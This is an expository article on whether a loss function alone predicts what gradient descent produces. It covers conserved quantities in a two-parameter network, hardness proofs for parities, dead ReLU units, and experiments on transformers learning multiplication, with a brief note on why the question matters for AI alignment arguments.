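# Whether a loss function alone predicts what gradient descent will produce

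## What a loss function settles and what it leaves open

To train a neural network, engineers choose a loss function, a formula that scores the network's outputs on example data and gives lower scores to better outputs. They then run an algorithm, usually some version of gradient descent, that changes the network in small steps to lower the score. The loss function expresses what the designers want, but it doesn't fully determine what training produces. Two runs with the same loss function can end at different networks, and a run can stop at a network far worse than the best one it could have reached. Theorists are still working out how much of the result they can predict from the loss function alone.

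### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To classify a small photograph, for example, a network multiplies the pixel values by parameters, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats these steps over several layers. Its output might be a probability for each of ten kinds of object. The architecture, meaning the arrangement of these operations, determines the range of functions the network could compute, and the parameters determine which one it does compute.

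A loss function assigns one number to each setting of a model's parameters. Researchers often picture this as a landscape, in which each setting is a location and the loss is the height of the ground there. The picture is exact for two parameters, but with billions of parameters the landscape has billions of horizontal directions, and intuitions from real hills become unreliable.

Lowering the loss requires a direction, and the gradient supplies it. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the slope of the loss in that parameter's direction. Gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. With θ standing for all the parameters, η for the learning rate and ∇L for the gradient of the loss, one step is

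θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ).

The computer then works out the slopes at the new location and takes another step, often many thousands of times.

The optimiser is the rule that turns slopes into steps. Plain gradient descent averages the slopes over all the training data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of data at each step, which takes less computation but makes the steps noisy. Adam, a very common optimiser, also divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's slopes, so that parameters with small slopes still move. The starting values of the parameters are called the initialisation, and engineers usually draw them at random at a scale they choose. The random seed is the number the computer uses to generate its random choices, so it fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data in a run.

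Plain gradient descent stops moving wherever the slope is zero in every direction. Such a point may be a global minimum, where the loss is lowest overall, a local minimum, where it is lowest only among nearby points, or a saddle point, from which it still falls in some direction. If the loss function is convex, or bowl-shaped, every such point is a global minimum. Neural network losses generally aren't convex, so a small gradient does not guarantee that training has reached the best solution, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

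### Two senses of "well specified"

A loss function is well specified in the weak sense if the model its designer intended reaches the lowest value the loss can take. It is well specified in the strict sense if only acceptable models reach that value.

A loss can be well specified in the weak sense but not in the strict one. Suppose a designer has a thousand labelled photographs of cats and dogs and a loss that penalises wrong labels. A network that recognises the animals gets every label right, so the loss is well specified in the weak sense. But a network that has memorised the thousand labels also gets every label right, as does one that detects grass, if the photographer happened to take all the dogs outdoors and all the cats indoors. The loss is therefore not well specified in the strict sense, and neither are most losses on a finite set of examples when the network is large enough to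 memorise them.

Writers on AI safety tend to use the strict sense. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Evan Hubinger calls an objective "outer aligned" when all the models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are aligned with human intentions. Infinite data rules out the network that memorised a thousand labels, and perfect training means that the run reaches the minimum, but real training has neither.

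### Four ways to miss the intended model

A call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, and the staff start hanging up on difficult customers. The number of calls finished is a misspecified loss, because the behaviour that scores best is not what the designer wants. Better optimisation makes the problem worse, and only a different measure can fix it.

In optimisation failure, a training run stops at a loss clearly above what the same network could reach. A two-finger typist who practises for speed can get stuck in a similar way. Speed is the right measure, and ten-finger typing would eventually be faster, but it would be slower for the first few weeks, so a typist who accepts only immediate improvements never switches. Optimisation failure is hard to recognise from a single run because a loss that has levelled off might be the lowest possible. Engineers usually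 discover the failure only when another run reaches a lower loss or a calculation shows that one is possible.

Several models can have equally low loss, and a training run ends at one of them. This is the problem of solution selection. Similarly, if a teacher reuses last year's multiplication test, a pupil who memorised the answers can get full marks, as can one who knows how to multiply. Zhao distinguishes whether training reaches a low loss from which well-fitting function it reaches, and notes that people sometimes conflate the two. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency towards one kind of solution its implicit bias when that tendency isn't written into the loss.

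A driver who took every lesson in a dry, flat town drives well there but skids on the first icy hill, which is a failure on new data. This kind of failure overlaps with solution selection, because a bad choice among equally good solutions often shows up only on data from outside the training set, as when the pupil who memorised the paper fails on new sums. The two problems can be distinguished by whether another run on the same loss and data could have produced a model that handles the new data. It could have in the pupils' case but not in the driver's, where no lesson included ice and the remedy is different lessons.

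A strictly well-specified loss rules out misspecification, and any minimiser that gradient descent reaches will meet the designer's criteria. It does not prevent optimisation failure, where gradient descent never reaches a minimiser.

### One loss, three endings

Take a network with one input x and two parameters, u and v, which computes f(x) = u·v·x. The first layer multiplies the input by u and the second multiplies the result by v. Suppose the designer wants the network to return its input unchanged, so that every training example pairs x with the target x. If the inputs have an average square of 1, half the average squared error comes to

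L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

The loss is zero exactly when uv = 1. Every such pair computes f(x) = x on all inputs, so the loss is well specified in the strict sense. The pairs form a curve with two branches, one through (1, 1) and one through (−1, −1). Wendin and Altafini (2025) analyze this landscape in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, a survey of networks without nonlinear functions between the layers. The landscape's only local minima are the global ones on the curve. The only other point where the gradient is zero is the origin, a saddle with loss 0.5.

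The slopes are v(uv − 1) for u and u(uv − 1) for v. The cleanest way to follow them is gradient flow, the idealisation in which the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the separate steps merge into a smooth path:

du/dt = v(1 − uv), dv/dt = u(1 − uv).

Consider how u² − v² changes along this path. Its rate of change is 2u·du/dt − 2v·dv/dt, which equals 2uv(1 − uv) − 2uv(1 − uv), or zero. The quantity never changes, so the starting point fixes it for good. Call its value c. A run that reaches a minimum must end where uv = 1 and u² − v² = c. Substituting v = 1/u gives u⁴ − cu² − 1 = 0, and hence

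u² = ½(c + √(c² + 4)).

A run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) has c = 0 and ends at (1, 1). A run that starts at (2, 0.1) has c = 3.99 and ends at about (2.06, 0.49).

The start (1, −1) also has c = 0, but u and v have opposite signs and the flow keeps v = −u. The equation for u becomes du/dt = −u(1 + u²), so u shrinks towards zero. The run approaches the saddle at the origin, and its loss falls smoothly from 2 and levels off at 0.5. An engineer watching only the loss curve would think the run had converged. Random batches would not help it escape the saddle, since each example's update preserves v = −u, but a disturbance to the parameters that breaks this relation would. Starting from (1, −0.999), the run ends very near (1, 1), and starting from (1, −1.001), it ends on the opposite branch, near (−1, −1).

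A random start almost never falls exactly on the line v = −u, and Wendin and Altafini cite results that gradient methods almost surely avoid saddles of this kind. But the loss is almost flat near the origin, so a run that passes close to it slows down. A small deviation from the line grows there roughly as eᵗ, where t is the time along the flow. An error of 10⁻¹⁶ in one parameter, about the size of a rounding error in double precision, needs about 37 units of time to grow to size one, or 3,700 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. An error of 10⁻⁷, typical of single precision, needs about 1,600 steps. A run stopped at step 2,000 could therefore fail or succeed depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

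Real optimisers take steps of finite size, and then u² − v² is no longer constant. Working out one step of gradient descent shows that it multiplies the quantity by 1 − η²(1 − uv)². With small steps the change is slight, and with large ones it moves the endpoint:

| Start | Rule | End | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | gradient flow | (1, 1) | 0 |
| (2, 0.1) | gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) | 0 |
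| (2, 0.1) | gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | (2.05, 0.49) | 0 |
| (2, 0.1) | gradient descent, learning rate 0.5 | (1.57, 0.64) | 0 |
| (2, 0.1) | equal small steps in u and v | (2.33, 0.43) | 0 |
| (1, −1) | gradient flow | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

The equal-step rule is a crude approximation of Adam, which evens out step sizes across parameters. At a minimum, the curvature of the loss across the valley is u² + v², and gradient descent can settle there only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by that curvature. At (2.06, 0.49) the limit is about 0.45, so a run with a learning rate of 0.5 overshoots and ends further along the curve, where the valley is wider. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) proves that, for deeper networks of this type, the balanced minimum, here (1, 1), is the flattest.

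The example is limited as evidence because all the minima in the table compute the same function. They have different parameters and would respond differently to further training, but a user could not tell them apart by their outputs. Only a run that ends at the saddle would give a user different outputs.

### From two parameters to real networks

In larger networks the difference can affect the outputs. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using plain SGD with a deliberately low learning rate. They varied the scale of the random initial parameters. At every scale the network classified more than 99.5% of its training photographs correctly, but its accuracy on unseen photographs fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the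 largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

Das and colleagues trace the effect to the same kind of conserved quantity as u² − v², which small steps barely change. Replacing SGD with Adam, with the data and learning rate held fixed, cut the gap from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3. A well-tuned SGD recipe closed the gap and reached 94.2% on unseen photographs, but it also penalized large parameters and trained on altered copies of the photographs, so it changed the loss and the data as well as the steps. The low learning rate was chosen for diagnosis and is not best practice. The experiment shows, for one family of networks on one dataset, that networks that fit the training data well can perform very differently on new data. It is equally good evidence that ordinary practice often narrows that range.

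Calculating the endpoint in advance quickly gets harder as networks grow. With two parameters, c and the branch of the curve identify the minimum. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that when u and v are 2×2 matrices, the conserved quantities narrow the endpoint only to a one-dimensional family. The starting point still determines which member the flow reaches, but finding that member requires following the path.

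Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network: the architecture, the data, the task that the loss expresses, and the learning rule, which includes the initialisation and settings such as the learning rate. The saddle example adds arithmetic precision to the list. All of these can be known, and anyone running the training can record every parameter at every step. Simon and colleagues say prediction is difficult because the ingredients interact in complex ways that depend subtly on the settings. They concede that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, but they expect a predictive theory to emerge. Running the training always reveals the outcome, so the open question is how much a person who knows only the loss can predict beforehand, and how much knowing each further ingredient helps.

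Arguments about AI safety often need to settle whether a loss function alone predicts what training will produce, because they concern systems that nobody has trained yet. CHAI's summary (2023) of an essay by Alex Turner describes one alignment strategy as capturing "what we want" in a loss function, training on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues ask how a learned model's objective might differ from the loss that produced it, which treats specifying a goal and learning it as separate problems. Forecasts of danger that start from the best-scoring model and promises of safety that start from a good loss function both assume that training ends where the loss is lowest. If many models tie for the lowest loss, both also need a claim about which of them training will reach.

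## Proofs about what gradient descent can and cannot reach

If secure cryptography exists, gradient descent cannot reach the lowest loss on every task in a reasonable number of steps. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument for this. A neural network of modest size can compute any function that an ordinary computer can compute quickly, so a method that always found the global minimum in a reasonable number of steps could learn every such function from examples. But cryptography relies on functions that are quick to compute and infeasible to learn from examples.

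The argument doesn't identify those tasks or explain how descent fails on them. To find out, theorists have mostly studied parity functions.

### Targets that leave almost no trace in the gradient

A parity function outputs whether the number of ones in a fixed subset of the input bits is odd or even. With 30 input bits there are 2³⁰ possible subsets, about a billion, and the learner has to find the one that produced the labels. A nearly right guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. If the true subset has 15 bits and the guess consists of 14 of them, the guess agrees with the labels on exactly half of all inputs, because the missing bit is a one as often as a zero. A guess that shares no bits with the true subset also agrees on exactly half.

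Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this observation into a theorem about gradients. Let H be a collection of possible targets, from which nature draws one target h at random, and let F_h(w) be the loss of a network with parameters w when h supplies the labels. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Any two targets in H are uncorrelated, meaning that the product h(x)h′(x) averages to zero over the inputs, and each target has an average square of at most 1.
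- The slopes of the network's output with respect to its parameters have an average squared length of at most G².
- The loss is the squared error, or a classification loss that changes no faster than the network's output does, with targets of +1 and −1.

Then, at any fixed w,

Var = E‖∇F_h(w) − E∇F_h′(w)‖² ≤ G²/|H|,

where the averages run over the random choice of target and |H| is the number of targets. The left side measures how much the gradient would change if the target were a different member of H.

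For the squared error ½(p(x) − h(x))², where p(x) is the network's output and h(x) is the target, the gradient is the average of p(x)∇p(x) minus the average of h(x)∇p(x). Only the second average depends on the target. Each of its entries is the correlation between h and one fixed function of x, the slope of the output with respect to one parameter. A fixed function cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets, just as an arrow of length 1 cannot have large components along many perpendicular axes, because the squares of its components add up to 1. The squared correlations, summed over all targets and parameters, are therefore at most G², so their sum for the average target is at most G²/|H|.

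For parities on 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most G/√(2³⁰), or G/32,768. The rest of the gradient is the same whichever subset is correct. SGD estimates the gradient from a batch of b examples, with a random error of order G/√b. That error shrinks to the size of the target-dependent part only when the batch holds about a billion examples, as many as there are distinct inputs.

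The bound holds for every architecture, however deep or wide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound for targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of smoothly distributed inputs rather than bits. The difficulty depends on the target being unknown, since an engineer who knew the subset in advance could set the network's starting weights to compute its parity.

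Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on random parities of d bits. The layer had 10d rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. This is more than enough units to compute any parity. The hinge loss they used reaches zero only if every output has the correct sign with some room to spare, so any network with zero loss on all inputs computes the parity. The loss is therefore well specified in the strict sense. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. Since the loss was well specified and the network had enough capacity, this is an optimisation failure.

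### Three pictures of lines

Random parities look artificial, so the same researchers built a task out of images. Each 28-by-28-pixel image showed one straight line, sloping up or down. The network received k images and had to report whether the number of downward slopes was odd or even. One part of the network, a standard image network, scored each image, and a second part combined the k scores.

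They trained this network in two ways. End-to-end training used only the final odd-or-even answer, while the other method added an auxiliary loss that scored the image network on an intermediate step, the direction of each line. With the auxiliary loss, 2,500 steps produced a good network for every k they tried. End-to-end training ran for 20,000 steps and worked for one or two images but failed completely at three, even though telling up from down and computing the parity of three bits are both easy. The end-to-end loss measured exactly what the designers wanted, but it gave the image network almost nothing to learn from.

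For an idealised version of the task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the target-dependent part of the gradient shrinks exponentially with k. For random parities, each extra bit halves the bound on the variance. For this task, ignoring the theorem's unspecified constant, three images of 784 pixels give a factor of about 0.16 per image. They also measured the signal in the actual network before training, as the ratio of the gradient's average correlation with the target to the variation in that correlation between examples. From three images on, the ratio was so small that sampling noise and rounding could hide the signal. Other researchers had run a similar experiment earlier and blamed local minima, but this measurement points to uninformative gradients.

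The remedy requires someone to know that line direction is the useful intermediate step and to label every picture with it.

### Slow descents and flat steps

Gradient descent can be impractically slow even when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network on curves made of three straight pieces. The network received a curve's height at 100 points and had to output where the curve bends and by how much. The answer is a fixed linear function of the heights, so a single layer can represent it and the squared error is convex. Gradient descent converges, but the number of steps it needs grows at least as fast as n^3.5 for n points. For 100 points, that is on the order of ten million steps.

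The surface is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, as the curvature did in the two-parameter example, so progress along the flattest direction is extremely slow. Replacing the layer with a convolution, which slides one small filter along the curve, reduced the number of steps needed to the order of n³, or about a million. Also rescaling the filter's inputs, so that all directions had similar curvature, made the number of steps independent of n. A deeper network with more capacity than the task needed still blurred the bends in the curve.

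Another experiment used a target shaped like a staircase. If the model includes the staircase itself, the slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent never moves. Replacing the steps with smooth approximations made training slow, and it failed from some starting values. Changing the optimiser to one that also uses only local information, but doesn't follow the gradient, was enough to solve the problem efficiently.

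### Averages and single examples

In the 1990s, Kearns had found the limit behind the parity results in a model of learning called statistical queries. A statistical-query learner asks for the average, over the data, of some function of the input and the label, and receives an answer that may be wrong by up to a fixed tolerance. It never sees individual examples. Every entry of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent on the full data, with a small error in each gradient, is a statistical-query method. Kearns proved that no such method can learn parities efficiently.

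Suppose answers may be off by 0.001. By the arrow argument, no query can have a correlation above 0.001 with more than a million parities. One uninformative answer is therefore acceptable for all the others, and each query rules out at most a million candidates. With 100 input bits there are about 10³⁰ parities, so the learner needs at least about 10²⁴ queries. With 30 bits the lower bound is only about a thousand queries, which is no obstacle. Kearns's theorem describes how the difficulty grows, but it cannot by itself explain a stall at 30 bits. An ordinary network's gradient presumably provides a much less efficient set of queries than the best possible one.

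Other methods can learn parities easily. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, note that each labelled example is a linear equation modulo 2, and that slightly more equations than bits are enough to solve for the subset of bits that determines the label. About 40 examples would be enough for 30 bits. They also trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 pictures of a 13-by-13 grid. Each square was black with probability one half, and the label depended on whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network fitted the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones.

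The training loss fell in that experiment, unlike in the one with 30 bits, because the network could memorise the labels for a fixed set of 1,000 pictures. Because parity is difficult to learn, gradient descent reached a bad solution. When every batch contains fresh examples, memorising doesn't help, and the same difficulty keeps the loss from falling.

The impossibility proof depends on the learner seeing only averages, so it doesn't apply to every kind of gradient descent. In a later paper, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Abbe and Sandon prove that SGD with one example per step can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. They choose starting weights that make the network emulate the other algorithm as SGD feeds it examples. These weights don't depend on the unknown target, and the result survives moderate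 noise. It no longer holds when each step averages over a large enough batch, again with some noise. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to use this construction, since one could just run the other algorithm. But it means that any proof of failure needs assumptions about the batch, the noise or the starting weights.

Abbe, Kamath and colleagues located the boundary more exactly. Let b be the batch size and ρ the error in each gradient entry, with entries scaled to lie between −1 and 1. If bρ is below 1/8, SGD on a suitably built model can imitate any method that learns from examples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², where n is the number of input bits, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. When ρ is about 0.001, the first result covers batches of up to roughly 125 examples, and the second covers batches of many millions. Their theorems don't settle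 what happens for batch sizes in between.

The evidence is more mixed for ordinary networks, which start from random weights. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues (2022) trained a variety of standard networks on sparse parities, where only k of the n bits matter. The networks learned them in a number of steps that grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, close to the statistical-query limit. Accuracy stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. By their analysis, SGD was strengthening the correct solution throughout the flat stretch, although neither the loss nor the error rate showed it. An engineer who stopped training during that stretch would have recorded a failure, even though the network would have learned the task with more steps.

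Even when the loss function and target are fixed, the starting weights can determine whether gradient descent learns efficiently. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) shows this for the full parity function, which depends on every input bit. Gradient descent learns it efficiently on regular networks if the initial weights are random signs, +1 or −1, but adding enough Gaussian noise to those signs prevents efficient learning.

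### ReLU networks that cannot reach their lowest loss

Other proofs concern whether training reaches the exact minimum, even on easy tasks. Suppose a single ReLU unit, which outputs w·x when that is positive and zero otherwise, is trained on two examples, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (−0.5, 1), each with target 1. The weights w = (1, 1.5) fit both. But if training starts at w = (−0.1, 0.1), the unit outputs zero on x₁, and small changes to the weights leave it at zero, so x₁ contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient descent fits x₂ alone and ends at w = (−0.44, 0.78), where w·x₁ is even more negative than at the start. Every nearby setting has an equal or higher loss, so this is a local minimum, and the output on x₁ stays wrong. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) proves that this happens under general conditions on two such examples, whose inputs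 must point in partly opposite directions.

*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) extends the idea to whole networks. A ReLU unit in the first hidden layer is inactive if it outputs zero on every possible input. Its parameters then have zero gradient on every batch, so SGD, Adam and other common optimisers never change them and the unit stays inactive. Random starting weights make some units inactive by chance. If each unit had a 1% chance of starting this way, a layer of 1,000 units would have a 99.7% chance of containing at least three inactive ones. The paper proves that a network with three inactive units cannot reach the lowest loss possible for the full network, provided that this lowest loss is above zero. As the first layer widens, the chance of missing the global minimum therefore approaches one at least exponentially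 fast, whatever the learning rates.

Increasing depth instead of width leads to the same conclusion. If all the weights in some later layer start negative, that layer outputs zero on every input, and the whole network computes a constant. With enough layers of limited width, this is almost certain to happen somewhere, but the number of layers needed can be enormous. A layer of ten units fed by ten others has 110 parameters, and if each is negative with probability one half, all of them are negative with a probability of about 10⁻³³. The argument based on width is far more relevant to real networks.

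The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks trained on squared error, with distinct training inputs from a bounded range and independent random starting parameters. The initial biases, the constants each unit adds to its weighted sum, must not be vanishingly small compared with the weights, but many engineers start them at exactly zero. The most restrictive condition is that the lowest achievable training loss must be above zero. A network large enough to memorise its training set can reach zero loss, usually even with some of its units missing. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to image classifiers like those of Das and colleagues, which fitted nearly all their training photographs.

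Do and colleagues write that SGD may well succeed in training deep networks, but that the explanation would have to be convergence to a loss "not too far away" from the optimum. Their theorem doesn't give the size of this gap. It might be a millionth of the loss, which a user wouldn't notice.

In a companion paper, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) examine whether the limitation also holds for performance on new data. They measure this by the true risk, the average loss over everything the data source could produce. Without assuming that the lowest loss is above zero, they prove that training any fully connected architecture with ReLU-like units has a nonzero chance of never reaching the best true risk. They call this result "rather weak", since a chance of one in a billion would satisfy it. Their proof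 that the chance approaches one covers only very deep networks.

### Landscapes without bad valleys

Some networks provably have no bad local minima. Furman and co-authors review this literature. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that every local minimum of the squared error is global in two-layer linear networks, and Kawaguchi later extended this to any depth. The network u·v·x from the previous section is the smallest two-layer example. For very wide networks, theorists have proved a weaker property, that from any point where the loss is above its minimum, some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way.

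Strict saddle points, where the surface curves downwards in at least one direction, are less of a problem for these networks. Suitable versions of gradient descent provably escape them in a reasonable number of steps. The origin in the two-parameter example is a strict saddle.

*Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a certain class of targets, gradient descent and SGD on deep ReLU networks reduce error on new data at the best possible rate as examples accumulate. The network's width must grow polynomially with the depth, the number of examples and the input dimension. According to the paper, these methods perform at least comparably to gradient methods with kernels, an older technique that fits a weighted sum of fixed similarity functions.

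These guarantees don't contradict the parity results, because the models they cover don't contain targets that are hard in the same way. Linear networks compute only linear functions, so they can't represent a parity. With kernels, evaluating the fitted function takes about as much computation as learning it, so no target can be quick to evaluate and slow to learn. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) chose tree tensor networks as a model simple enough for proofs that still contains hard targets.

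A linear network is a chain of matrices, each applied to the output of the one before. A tree tensor network arranges its parts in a tree, and each part multiplies the inputs it receives from its branches, as in (x, y) → xy. Tree tensor networks can therefore compute any logical formula in which each variable appears once. Parity is such a formula, so by Kearns's theorem gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every function these networks can compute.

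Furman and colleagues prove that for every target the network can represent, including the hard ones, every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum. A parameter setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squares. In the network u·v·x, this means that u and v have equal size, so u² − v² = 0. Gradient flow preserves minimum norm in tree tensor networks, just as it preserves u² − v² in u·v·x, so a run that starts with minimum norm keeps it. Even without minimum norm, there is always a path to lower loss along which the loss never increases.

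Furman and colleagues suggest that saddle points cause the difficulty instead. They examine a tree tensor network that should compute the parity of n bits, at the point where it gives equal weight to "odd" and "even" on every input. This point is a saddle, and they prove that within a distance r of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). The drop is small because an improvement needs a coordinated change in all n/2 of the parts that read the input, so the gain is a product of many small numbers. At the origin of the two-parameter example, moving a distance of 0.1 in the best direction lowers the loss by about 0.005. At the parity saddle with 32 bits, moving the same distance lowers it by at most a constant times 10⁻¹⁷. The parity saddle has no downward curvature, so the guarantees for strict saddles don't apply.

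The proof establishes that the saddle exists and how flat it is, but not that training runs pass near it. Furman and colleagues only conjecture that similar saddles explain other hard targets. Their result seems to conflict with the 2017 paper, which attributed the difficulty to uninformative gradients and explicitly not to saddle points. The two explanations may be much the same, since the gradient on such a flat surface is almost zero and carries almost no information about which way to go.

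### From worst cases to ordinary tasks

A worst-case theorem shows that gradient descent fails on at least one target in a large family, but it doesn't establish how common such targets are. The result holds for any family that contains the parities, even if training succeeds on nearly every other target in it. Furman and colleagues also argue that an explanation of why deep learning works has to mention some property of practical tasks, because an explanation that covered every target would also cover parity, where training fails.

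Abbe and Sandon suggested in 2018 that the property might be cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from a family. The lower it is, the harder the family is to learn. For parities on n bits it is 2⁻ⁿ. If only three of 30 bits matter, it is 1/4,060, which leaves a much larger signal. They believe that images and sounds are further still from the hard extreme. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights is likely to compute something slightly related to the colour of that pixel, which gives gradient descent a signal to start from. They offer no proof of this intuition, but it fits the success of gradient descent in image recognition.

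The pictures of lines show why it shouldn't be relied on too far. Reading each picture is an ordinary image task, and the difficulty came entirely from how the final answer combined three results. A practical task could have the same structure if an intermediate skill brings no reward until several other skills are in place. Abbe and Sandon discuss arithmetic as another possible case, and long multiplication fits this description.

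Most of these proofs also do not show which of several low-loss models a training run will reach. Theorems about margins, the distances between a classifier's examples and the boundary between classes, do show this for some networks and optimisers.

A worst-case proof can give engineers a mechanism to look for in a particular task, and they can sometimes check for it before training. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this by measuring the gradient's signal at the starting weights, and found that it had almost vanished at three images. The measurement needed the architecture, the starting weights and the data as well as the loss.

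## Experiments on tasks whose correct solution is known

Researchers can use a task with a known solution to tell whether gradient descent has failed to minimise the loss or the network cannot reach a lower one. They first show that the network can represent the solution, either by writing down suitable weights or by training an identical network with extra help. They then train a fresh copy with the ordinary loss alone. If the copy stalls at a higher loss than the solution gives, the network's size cannot explain the failure. Only simple tasks allow this, so the experiments are artificial, and each result holds only for the network sizes and settings tested.

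### Four digits times four digits

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes a sequence of tokens, here mostly single digits. At every position, its attention heads retrieve information from earlier positions. The networks had to give the product without writing out intermediate steps.

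Long multiplication goes column by column. Number the digits from the right, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units of the two factors and c₀ is the units digit of the product. For column k, add up all the products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k and call the result sₖ. Then

ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10, rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ/10⌋,

where ĉₖ is the running sum, cₖ the digit to write down and rₖ the carry into the next column. For 12 × 34 the columns are:

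| Column k | Products | Carry in | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit cₖ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2·4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1·3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits give 408 when read from the bottom. With four-digit factors, c₀ depends on one product of digits, c₃ on ten and c₆ on all sixteen. But a network that has the running sum for one column needs nothing else from the earlier columns to continue.

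Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplication examples with the standard language-model loss, which penalises the model for assigning a low probability to the correct next digit. The model got about 81% of the digits right but at most about 1% of the complete products. It did equally badly on its training examples, so it had not memorised them. Training for 60 passes through the data did not help, and a 12-layer transformer did no better.

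A two-layer network identical to the one that failed reached 100% on 1,000 new multiplication problems after training with *implicit chain of thought*. Its first training examples included the working between the question and the answer, which for 12 × 34 would be 48 + 360 (408). After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network was then doing the same task as the one that failed, in the same format. This architecture therefore has weights that solve the task, and the standard run is an optimisation failure.

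The standard network learned c₀ and c₁ almost at once, then the leading digit c₇, and later c₂. It never learned c₃ to c₆. It could learn c₇ early, even though that digit depends on all sixteen products, because during training it receives the correct earlier digits when it predicts the next one. Given the lowest seven digits of the answer, a rough estimate of its size is enough to determine the eighth. A rough estimate is not enough to determine the middle digits.

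To find out what the failed network was missing, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. The middle output digits responded properly to the early input digits in the successful network but not in the failed one. The successful network's first layer fetched pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions, and its second layer collected the information each column needed. If an attention head fetches only one of the ten products that determine c₃, the guess probably improves very little until the other nine are also available, which would make the middle digits resemble the parity tasks.

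The researchers therefore attached a small linear readout to two attention heads in the second layer and added an auxiliary loss, the squared error between the readout and the running sum ĉₖ. In the example above, the targets would be 8, 10 and 4. A two-layer network trained this way from the start reached 99% accuracy without any written working in its training data. It learned the digits from the outside inwards, with c₅ last.

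Bai and colleagues conclude that standard training gets stuck in a local optimum. Their evidence is a flat loss, which a saddle point or very slow descent would also produce. They also say that larger networks don't help, but they cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that levelled off at 95%, far above 1%. Size, earlier training or different data can evidently make a large difference, so their paper's title is too broad.

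The result concerns small models that answer directly, so it doesn't measure the limits of current frontier systems. Bai and colleagues note that some recent proprietary models solve multi-digit multiplication, possibly by using tools. A model that writes out its working or calls a calculator avoids the difficulty.

Nobody could have predicted the plateau from the loss function, which also trains language models successfully on other tasks. The column formulas would have helped, since they show how many products each digit needs. But a ranking based only on those formulas would have placed c₇ among the hardest digits, and the network learned it third.

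### A dispute about the layout

Bai and colleagues argue that multiplication is hard because it has long-range dependencies, meaning that the network must combine digits far apart in the sequence. Wei (2026) disagrees in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. A child doing long multiplication on paper looks only at neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the long distances come from writing both numbers on a single line and requiring the answer after a fixed number of layers.

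Wei instead writes the problem in binary on a two-dimensional grid. The cell in row i and column j starts with the product aᵢbⱼ. At each step, values move one cell diagonally towards the first column, where carries pass down one row at a time. After enough steps, the first column holds the answer. For 5 × 7, or 101 × 111 in binary, the sums of the five diagonals are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1, and resolving the carries gives 100011, which is 35. At each step, a cell's new value depends only on that cell and its immediate neighbours.

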